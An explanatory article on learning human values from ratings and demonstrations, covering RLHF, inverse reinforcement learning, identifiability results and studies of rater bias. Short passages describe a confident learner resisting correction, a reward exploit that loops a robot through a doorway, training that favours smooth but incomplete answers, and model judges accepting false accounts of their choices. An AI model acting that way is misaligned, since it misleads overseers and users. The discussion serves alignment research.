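# Can an AI system learn human values from feedback when it differs from the people who rate it?

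## How does a system learn values from people, and how can it differ from them?

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to have a machine work out what people want from their judgements and behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write the goal as a program. Most useful work is like this, unlike chess, where the goal is easy to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would need to express success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often reward behaviour that ruins the egg. Instead, people can judge or demonstrate the task, and the machine can infer the formula. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all trained chat assistants this way.

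The learner is the AI system in training. A rater is a person who gives it feedback by scoring, comparing or demonstrating behaviour. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action according to how good it is. The return is the total reward over a whole course of behaviour, such as a complete conversation or a drive across town.

Feedback is evidence of a rater's values, but it has to be interpreted. A rater who prefers one answer may have missed a mistake in it, or may lack the training to recognise one. The system's conclusions therefore depend on the assumptions about the rater that its designers built into it, and those assumptions are most likely to be wrong where the system and the rater differ.

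### Scores, comparisons and demonstrations

A score is a mark that a rater gives to one piece of behaviour on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical scale for chatbot answers, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A thumbs-up button is a cruder kind of score. Scores carry absolute information, an advantage that *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) builds on. A mark of 1 indicates that an answer was bad, while a lost comparison indicates only that another answer was better.

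Raters usually compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong. Some rating forms let people record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but trainers often discard this and keep only which answer the person preferred.

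In a demonstration, the rater does the task and the learner watches. Each example provides a lot of information, but the rater has to be able to do the task. Nobody can show a many-jointed robot with a nonhuman body how to move. A major reason to use judgements instead is that people can often judge a task they can't do. For example, many people who can't do a backflip can tell a good one from a bad one.

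### Learning from judgements

The standard method for learning from people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In RLHF, a model learns the reward from people instead of a programmer specifying it.

In the 2017 version by Christiano and colleagues, the learner acted in an Atari game or a simulated robot body and adjusted its behaviour to earn more predicted reward. The system showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The system then used all the comparisons so far to update a reward model, which is a model trained on ratings to predict how raters would score new behaviour. The learner adjusted to the updated predictions, the person compared clips of its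 new behaviour, and the cycle repeated. Each comparison took contractors three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the learner did, and for the rest it relied on the reward model's predictions of their judgments.

Developers apply the same idea to language models in stages, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. They first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT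 of 2022 used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

Developers now repeat this cycle many times and combine it with other methods. In the November 2026 revision of the book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AI judges now supply many of the comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but not bias. Human feedback has low bias only in relative terms, since the same book lists predictable habits of human raters, such as preferring long answers and answers that agree with them. Collecting more ratings from the same people preserves these systematic errors.

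### From choices to numbers

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that links returns, which nobody observes, to choices, which the trainer can record. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $G(A)$ for the return of behaviour $A$. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(G(A)-G(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

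$\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two returns are equal, the rater chooses A half the time. If A's return is higher by 1, the chance is $1/(1+0.368)$, or about 73%. If it is higher by 3, the chance is about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

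When the same formula is used to describe people, it is called Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational rater chooses better options more often, and makes fewer errors as the gap in value grows. Researchers usually multiply the gap by a number $\beta$ that represents how reliable the rater is. With $\beta = 3$, a gap of 1 produces the right choice 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random.

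Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is $-\log \sigma$ of the winner's predicted score minus the loser's, so it is much larger for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant wrong one. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 3 in favour of A. If the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.05. If the rater chose B, it is about 3.05, and the training step pulls the two scores together.

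Even in simple cases, people press the wrong button more often than this curve predicts. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 10, it predicts about one wrong choice in 22,000. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted reliability of any choice at 95%, however large the gap.

### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. The learner assumes the behaviour it observes is good and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour.

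The search goes in circles. The learner proposes a reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would act, compares the result with the demonstrations, and revises the proposal. The expensive part is working out how such a person would act, since, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem at every revision. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, present the task as Bayesian inference:

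$$P(R \mid \text{demonstration}) \propto P(\text{demonstration} \mid R)\,P(R).$$

A candidate reward function $R$ is more credible if it was plausible beforehand and if a person who wanted what $R$ rewards would probably have taken the actions the learner observed. To compute how probable those actions are, the learner again needs a model of the person, usually an optimal or noisily optimal planner.

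Behaviour cloning, which copies people's actions, is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning but has trouble in situations that no demonstration covered. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents inverse reinforcement learning as the approach that generalises better. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a system that sees someone avoid spinach at home and concludes that they dislike it can predict what they will order in a restaurant, where a record of their movements around a kitchen would be of little use.

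Many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. A reward function that gives zero to everything, for example, makes every action equally good, so it fits any demonstration. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which begins by characterising all the reward functions under which a given way of acting is optimal. Later methods narrow the possibilities with further assumptions. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner only has to find the weights. For driving, the features might be speed, distance to other cars and time in each lane. Treating these features as known presupposes that the learner and the driver represent the road in the same way.

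RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning developed as separate fields with separate tools, but in both, the system infers which preferences would have produced the behaviour it observed. In RLHF, that behaviour is a rater's choice, such as picking one of two clips.

### Values, feedback and what the learner pursues

It is easy to confuse what the rater values, what the rater's feedback indicates, and what the trained learner pursues. The word "value" adds to the confusion. Lambert observes that in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral or ethical principle, and that papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them.

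Suppose a tenant asks an AI system to summarise a lease and wants to know about anything that could cost money. One summary reads smoothly but omits a penalty clause, while another is clumsy but includes it. The tenant, who has not read the lease, picks the smooth one. The feedback now favours a summary that the tenant would have rejected after reading the document. A system trained on thousands of such choices may go on to write summaries that are smoother and more assured than any the raters compared, and the ratings don't show whether people would have liked those. In this example, the feedback differs from the tenant's values and the system's aim differs from the feedback. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

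*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes how limited attention can make feedback differ from raters' values. Votes split about evenly when two options are close in value, but also when they differ greatly and noticing the difference takes time or effort that raters do not spend. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the options nearly equal values in both cases, so it scores a serious hidden flaw as a trivial one. Inattention does no harm if raters pay equally little attention to every comparison, because all the estimated gaps shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The harm comes from uneven attention, which occurs whenever some qualities, such as fluency, are easier to check than others, such as truth.

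### What perfect feedback would reveal

Suppose, though, that raters make only the mistakes the formula allows. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a learner could discover from unlimited feedback of various kinds. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data determine it uniquely, given the stated assumptions. The result for comparisons is encouraging, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates it simply as Proposition 3.1. If raters see everything and are Boltzmann-rational, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible course of behaviour, up to a single constant added to every return.

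The proof relies on the fact that the logistic function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so anyone who knows the exact choice probability can convert it back into a difference in returns. For example, if raters prefer trip A to trip B 73% of the time, and trip B to trip C 95% of the time, then with $\beta = 1$, A's return is 1 higher than B's and B's is 3 higher than C's. If C's return is 0, B's is 3 and A's is 4. The returns could also be 100, 103 and 104, but adding 100 to every trip doesn't change which is best. The comparisons therefore also determine the best policy, where a policy is a complete rule for how to act. They also determine how all the other policies rank by average return, which is useful because real training often stops short of the best one.

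The reward function can stay ambiguous. One rule might give a courier robot 10 points for handing over a parcel. Another might give it 4 points for reaching the door and 6 more for the handover, and take back the 4 if it walks away with the parcel. Every finished delivery run has the same total under both rules, so comparing finished runs can't distinguish the rules. The best policy is also the same under both.

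The result depends on the raters making errors. A rater who never made a mistake would reveal only the order, A over B over C. That order isn't enough for the learner to choose between trip B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. With the returns above, B is better, because it is worth 3 and the coin toss averages 2. But returns of 4, 1 and 0 fit the same order, and with those the coin toss is better. How often Boltzmann-rational raters choose the worse option shows how much better the other one is. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on this exact pattern of error.

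The full set of assumptions is demanding:

1. Raters see everything that matters about both courses of behaviour.
2. Their choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with one fixed $\beta$.
3. The data are unlimited, with enough repeats of every possible pair to reveal the exact probabilities.
4. All the feedback reflects a single, unchanging set of values.
5. A sum of rewards captures those values, and raters judge by that sum.
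6. The learner goes to work in the same environment in which it learned.

Disagreement among raters breaks the fourth assumption. This is a separate problem, with its own literature on whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

The fifth assumption does not specify what people are judging. If a driver speeds around a blind bend and happens to meet nobody, a rater judging the outcome would call the drive quick and harmless, while one judging the decision would call it reckless. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the standard "return-based" model, in which raters add up what happened, from a "regret-based" model, in which they compare each action with the best available. A learner that applies one model to raters who follow the other will draw the wrong conclusions, even from sincere answers.

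Lang and colleagues call the second assumption false in practice. They use it as an optimistic case and expect real raters to cause at least as much trouble. The assumption can also be tested against data. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 3 points higher than C, then A must score 4 points higher than C, and raters must choose A over C 98% of the time. Xing checked this kind of consistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The votes contained cycles too large to be explained by sampling noise, and giving each model a single score cannot reproduce them. In Xing's theory, uneven attention causes such cycles. But the site pools votes from many people, so differences in taste could also contribute.

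### Ways in which learner and rater can differ

The favourable case excludes any learner that can see, know or do things its raters cannot. Real learners differ from people in at least five ways.

A learner may observe things that its raters don't. For example, a chat assistant that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down based only on the final answer.

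A system can differ from the people who rate it in what it knows. An assistant that prepares a tax return may apply a rule the client has never heard of. The client can see every line of the form and still lack the expertise to tell whether the rule is right. The client may also know something the assistant does not, such as a pending divorce.

A system can have different concepts from the people it learns from. In an example from Rane and colleagues, a person is standing in a bike lane but has no notion of a bike lane at that moment. An observer who divides the street into pavement, bike lane and road, and assumes that everyone else does too, may conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

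A system can differ from the people who rate it in its abilities. Dandekar and colleagues imagine a car with two routes, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one inland. A rater who thinks the car drives flawlessly will prefer the cliff road. If the car steers less well than that, it goes over the edge by following a preference that made sense for a better driver.

Learners can generalise differently from the same behaviour. In the earlier example, a person leaves spinach uneaten at home. One learner infers that the person dislikes spinach, and another infers that they dislike the way their family cooks it. The two learners make the same predictions about meals at home but different predictions about meals in a restaurant.

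Skalse and colleagues proved that feedback that reveals only the average reward of an action does not determine the action's value in an environment where the outcomes have different probabilities. Suppose a commuter's demonstrations reveal only that taking the bus has an average reward of 7, in a city where the bus is on time 70% of the time. That average fits a reward of 10 for a punctual bus and 0 for a late one. It also fits 1 for punctual and 21 for late, even though this rates a late bus above a punctual one. In a city where half the buses are late, the first reward function values the bus at 5 and the second at 11. Other pairs that fit the same average could give any value in the second city. Comparisons avoid this problem, because a rater who compares a punctual trip with a late one reveals the two rewards separately. But even unlimited comparisons do not determine the reward in situations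 that could never have arisen during training. There, the learned values depend on how the learner generalises, which may differ from how people do.

### What would count as success

Whether any of these differences would make the learner fail depends on how success is defined, and researchers define it in at least three ways. The strictest is recovering the rater's values, meaning that the learned reward function matches the rater's own. A less strict standard is acting well by those values, whether or not the learner has worked out what they are. The third is acting safely, which means avoiding disasters and leaving people able to step in and correct the system.

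As the courier robot illustrates, a learner can act well on a reward function that differs from the rater's. Skalse and colleagues therefore ask whether the ambiguity left by each kind of feedback matters for the intended use. It often doesn't when the environment is fixed. If the environment may change, acting well requires something closer to recovering the rater's reward function, because two reward functions that led to the same actions in training can lead to different ones afterwards.

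Safety is less closely related to the other two standards. A car that always takes the inland road stays out of the sea, though it may waste an hour of its passengers' day and may have learned nothing about how they weigh time against risk. A car that has their values exactly right can still drive into the sea if it overrates its own steering. The standards may even conflict. Lambert notes that a utility function inferred from people can be in tension with corrigibility, a system's willingness to cooperate when its makers try to correct it. A learner has less reason to accept correction when it is confident that it has the values right, even though its confidence is not evidence that it does.

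## Can a rater's values be told apart from a rater's mistakes?

Unlimited comparisons reveal a rater's returns only if the learner already knows the pattern of the rater's errors. Otherwise, the learner has to work out both what the person wants and how good the person is at getting it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

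### Three reasons to eat cake

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner $p$ combined with a reward function $R$. The planner is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, including all their skill, bias and confusion. Together, the planner and reward function produce a policy $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$, and an observer sees only $\pi$.

Suppose a diner chooses cake over fruit at every meal. At least three pairs fit:

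| Diner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What a helpful assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the higher reward | cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | picks the lower reward | fruit |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | picks cake whatever the rewards | either |

All three will order cake tomorrow as well, so watching more meals can't rule any of them out. The theorem shows more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward function.

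Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews results showing that a learner with the right model of how someone plans can determine that person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two sufficiently different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks such a model, and it can't separate the person's values from their mistakes even though it knows what they would do in every possible situation.

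A tie like this matters for an assistant because it has to act on the reward function, and the cake-lover and the cake-hater need opposite kinds of help. In physics, the tie would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that builds on the theorem, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, people can use either one to predict. An assistant's potential loss can be measured as regret, the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the chosen policy earns. Whatever policy the assistant chooses, its regret under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could incur.

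### Why the simplest explanation is not the true one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function.

Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. A few extra lines turn that program into the creature of habit, with a planner that outputs the behaviour and a reward function that is always zero. A few different lines turn it into the rational cake-lover, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that picks the highest reward. Adding two minus signs to the cake-lover produces the cake-hater. All three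 explanations are within a few lines of the shortest possible.

The true pair probably needs many more lines, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of these shoppers would have to include the size of each distortion, and their behaviour doesn't show that it is a distortion. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what is rational.

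They also have a proof that doesn't depend on the conjecture. They reverse the reward function in the true pair and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is barely longer. Even if the true pair were the simplest explanation, the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A programming language could be designed to express the true pair of planner and reward function in a single character, but its designer would already need to know that pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the creature of habit, whose reward function is the simplest possible, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the other two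 diners.

### Which assumptions to add

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A machine would need some too.

The most direct approach is to specify how people err. Boltzmann rationality already does this, and it rules out the cake-hater because it assumes people choose better options more often. Designers can add particular biases, but assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes would infer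 that the student wanted to finish on time. A system that assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student loves writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

Philosophers faced a similar problem in interpreting strangers. In the 1973 essay *Radical Interpretation*, Donald Davidson asked how anyone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. What the speaker means depends on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposed a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis, in a 1974 essay with the same title, allowed for more error. Lewis's interpreter asks what it would be reasonable to believe and want after living the speaker's life, and looks for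 beliefs and desires that give the speaker good reasons for acting.

Charity rules out the cake-hater, since nobody has good reason to do the opposite of what they want. It works less well on ordinary weaknesses. Read charitably, a smoker who has failed to quit ten times looks rather like someone who wants to smoke. Charity also assumes that the interpreter and the person being interpreted have a similar sense of what is reasonable. A human interpreter can draw on their own experience of human life for this, but a machine's designers have to supply it, which means choosing the normative assumptions themselves.

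Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead. They simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids, some planning perfectly and others with one of five biases, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. Each type also had a version with random noise. A neural network learned how a demonstrator plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the unknown rewards behind 1,000 more. The researchers scored it by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring how much true reward those plans earned. The average was 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 79.7% when they trained the same network to assume Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect ones.

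A second version was given no known rewards. It started by assuming that demonstrators were optimal, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit, and earned 86.4%. When the researchers removed the starting assumption, the figure fell to 2.6%. Yet the version without the assumption predicted behaviour best. For perfect demonstrators on grids with new walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% with the assumption. As the theorem would lead one to expect, it predicted well despite having learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted.

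Learning the biases requires the demonstrator to plan in the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Someone must also know the true rewards in the first set of tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that this is hard with real people, because experimenters would have to infer those rewards from behaviour or from what people report, and the biases under study may have distorted both. The neural network also planned only approximately. With perfect demonstrators, it earned about 87%, while an exact planner earned 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that approximate planning lost more than learning the biases gained.

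Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand, calling a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, but they give her opposite reward functions. Her reasoning would show which is right, because it would reveal whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behavior. But an observer examining her brain would first have to know which activity represents the cards.

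### What a slightly wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed that, in the worst case, a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. For choices on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, they proved that a model can be as close as one likes to the real person and the inferred rewards can still have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

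The proof changes the imagined person's behaviour only at the exact actions on record. Suppose someone with an odd reward function is vastly more likely to choose angles within a tiny window around each recorded one. The windows are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the records are now strong evidence for the odd reward function. A learner that uses the ordinary model misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider this construction too contrived to be likely in practice.

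They also proved a reassuring result. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate. Let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the learner's model of it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the limit on the squared error. The number $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, though they give a simple navigation task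 where it fails.

The guarantee can be very loose. One formula covers short-sighted people, who discount future rewards more steeply than the model assumes. Suppose there are four possible actions, rewards are at most 1 in size, and each step of delay reduces a reward to 0.9 of its value for the person but to 0.99 in the model. The formula's upper limit on the divergence is then 720. Even a divergence of 5 would mean that the model typically gives the person's choices less than a hundredth of their true probability.

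Experiments by Hong and colleagues are important evidence. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the players from a near-perfect pilot to an imitation of them, the error in the inferred rewards fell. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position. The researchers also moved the model straight towards the truth, which a designer could not do without knowing the truth.

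Skalse and Abate (2022) are more pessimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they worked out exactly which errors a model can tolerate. For an error to be tolerable, the real person must behave exactly as the model predicts someone with an equivalent reward function would. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. An error in $\beta$, the reliability number in the Boltzmann formula, meets this condition because a person with $\beta=2$ behaves like a person with $\beta=1$ whose rewards are all twice as large, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

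In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even a slight mistake in a learner's model of the person can badly distort the rewards it infers. For example, suppose the learner assumes that the person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. It considers a reward function that gives a courier robot 990 points for entering a doorway and takes away 1,000 when it leaves on the next step. Discounted by one step, the penalty is worth 990, so the two cancel. Adding them doesn't change the behaviour the learner expects, so no demonstration can count against them. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.95, the penalty is worth only 950, and every trip through the doorway gains 40 points. If delivering a parcel is worth 10, the best plan is then to keep walking in and out of the doorway instead of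 delivering parcels.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error as the distance between two sets of numbers, which is how Hong and colleagues measure it. A reward function that gives cake 0.001 is very close to one that gives it −0.001, but they lead to opposite choices. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the doorway problem.

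Both sets of results can be correct because they allow different reward functions. A learner can't wrongly infer a doorway bonus when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but a reward model with millions of parameters could. The optimistic result is therefore most convincing where designers have good reason to limit what they assume people might want, and that limit is itself a normative assumption.

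### When mistakes are informative

Biased people can be better to learn from than rational ones, provided the learner knows the bias. Chan and colleagues found this in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, which put different weights on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four, so a learner watching this driver gained almost no information about which one applied (0.004 units out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward function put enough weight on speed, and otherwise merged. The learner gained 0.70 units from watching this driver, about the same as narrowing four possibilities down to two.

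In small random decision problems, given enough data, every bias they tested except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did. They also proved that in some problems a rational person reveals nothing about the reward function while a Boltzmann-rational person reveals it completely. As with comparisons, how often a person errs shows how much better one option is than another, and a rational person's choices lack this information because they contain no errors.

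The same biases do a lot of harm if the learner models them wrongly. When the learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with a worse estimate of their values than its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. The learner concludes that the walker values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

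However, the model of the bias does not have to be perfect. In many of the tests, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The people in these tests were all simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that a learner would need precise models of irrationality to actually benefit from it. They also suggest training demonstrators to act short-sightedly, to make their preferences easier to infer.

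### Demonstrators who are still learning

Some mistakes fade with practice. A person who has just joined a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, so their early choices are a poor guide to what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied what an AI system can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much the person enjoyed them.

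They first assume only that the person improves, meaning that the average reward lost per choice shrinks towards zero. The system can then find the best option simply by predicting whatever the person did last. When rewards run from 0 to 1 and there is a single repeated choice, its total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. But it can't reliably learn anything beyond the best option. Someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or may enjoy every genre equally, and either way they lose nothing by watching thrillers.

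The system can learn how much the person values every option under a stronger assumption, that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The system counts how often the person picks each option and uses the formula to work out the values from those frequencies. If the person picks thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, with $\beta=1$, thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies. The person's early experiments affect the result less as the count grows. If the person's total error after $T$ choices grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the system's total error grows only slightly faster, so its average error still approaches zero.

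The guarantee is weaker for options the person rarely picks. It also requires the system to know $\beta$ and the person to end up with the right estimates. A film-goer who never gives subtitled films a fair chance may settle into a habit without learning what they would have liked.

### Testing for a bias

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied biases that do not fade. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and updates sensibly on what they perceive. The trouble is in the perception. One kind of user, with a static bias, perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds at rate $\mu$ then seems to succeed at rate

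$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

To a user with $u=0.9$ and $v=0.3$, options that succeed 50% and 80% of the time seem to succeed 60% and 78% of the time. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world where 60% and 78% are the true rates. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who doesn't see outcomes can't tell the two users apart, however many choices it watches. In their simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user were right half the time, no better than chance. A simulated observer that also saw the real rewards could tell the users apart.

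A user with confirmation bias is less likely to notice a failure when they already expect success. Such users can keep choosing a bad option forever. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, they lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased users. Biechy and colleagues proved that a system can expose this bias by intervening, if the user is confident enough at the start. The system makes the chosen option fail repeatedly, and an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased user keeps choosing it. Whether a system can expose the bias just by watching the user remains an open question.

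The formula called for up to 260 forced failures, but in simulation 16 were enough to make the choices of the two kinds of user 90% distinct. A version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds and imposed about 10 failures on an unbiased user. The test does not work on every bias. If $v=0$, a user with a static bias perceives every failure correctly, so forced failures do not reveal the bias.

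This does not overturn Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because their observer already knows how the person would respond to every intervention. The test distinguishes between two kinds of user that the designers described in advance. Someone who keeps ordering cake after sixteen bad slices may be ignoring the evidence, or may keep ordering because they like the café.

Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people. They say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for a real service, and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They add that safe studies would need consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can check.

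## How good are human ratings, and does training exploit their flaws?

Those last experiments used simulated people, whose biases the designers had chosen. The ratings used to train chat assistants come largely from real people, who often work quickly and on topics they know little about, so some of their ratings are bound to be wrong. The harm depends less on the number of mistakes than on whether they tend in the same direction, because training pushes the learner towards whatever the ratings favour on average.

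### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each and pick the better one. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs.

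Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer instead, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

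Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen. The experiment suggests that many preferences are unstable, since someone who will readily defend either answer probably had no strong reason for picking the first. A direct test would ask people to rate the same pair twice, which Wu did not do. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labelling, where nobody swaps the answers and the dataset records the one the rater picked.

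Some of the people who missed a swap may also have kept their original preference. In 69 of the 200 trials, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, as if they had not read the new page closely. In 42 trials they gave reasons taken from the swapped answer, and in 71 their reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Nine people who had not objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. The page showed only one answer, while professional rating tools often keep both in view.

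Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen language models acting as judges. Each model picked one answer from each of 200 pairs, and Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the people, because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without giving reasons, four models accepted the false account far more often. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 1.5% to 52%.

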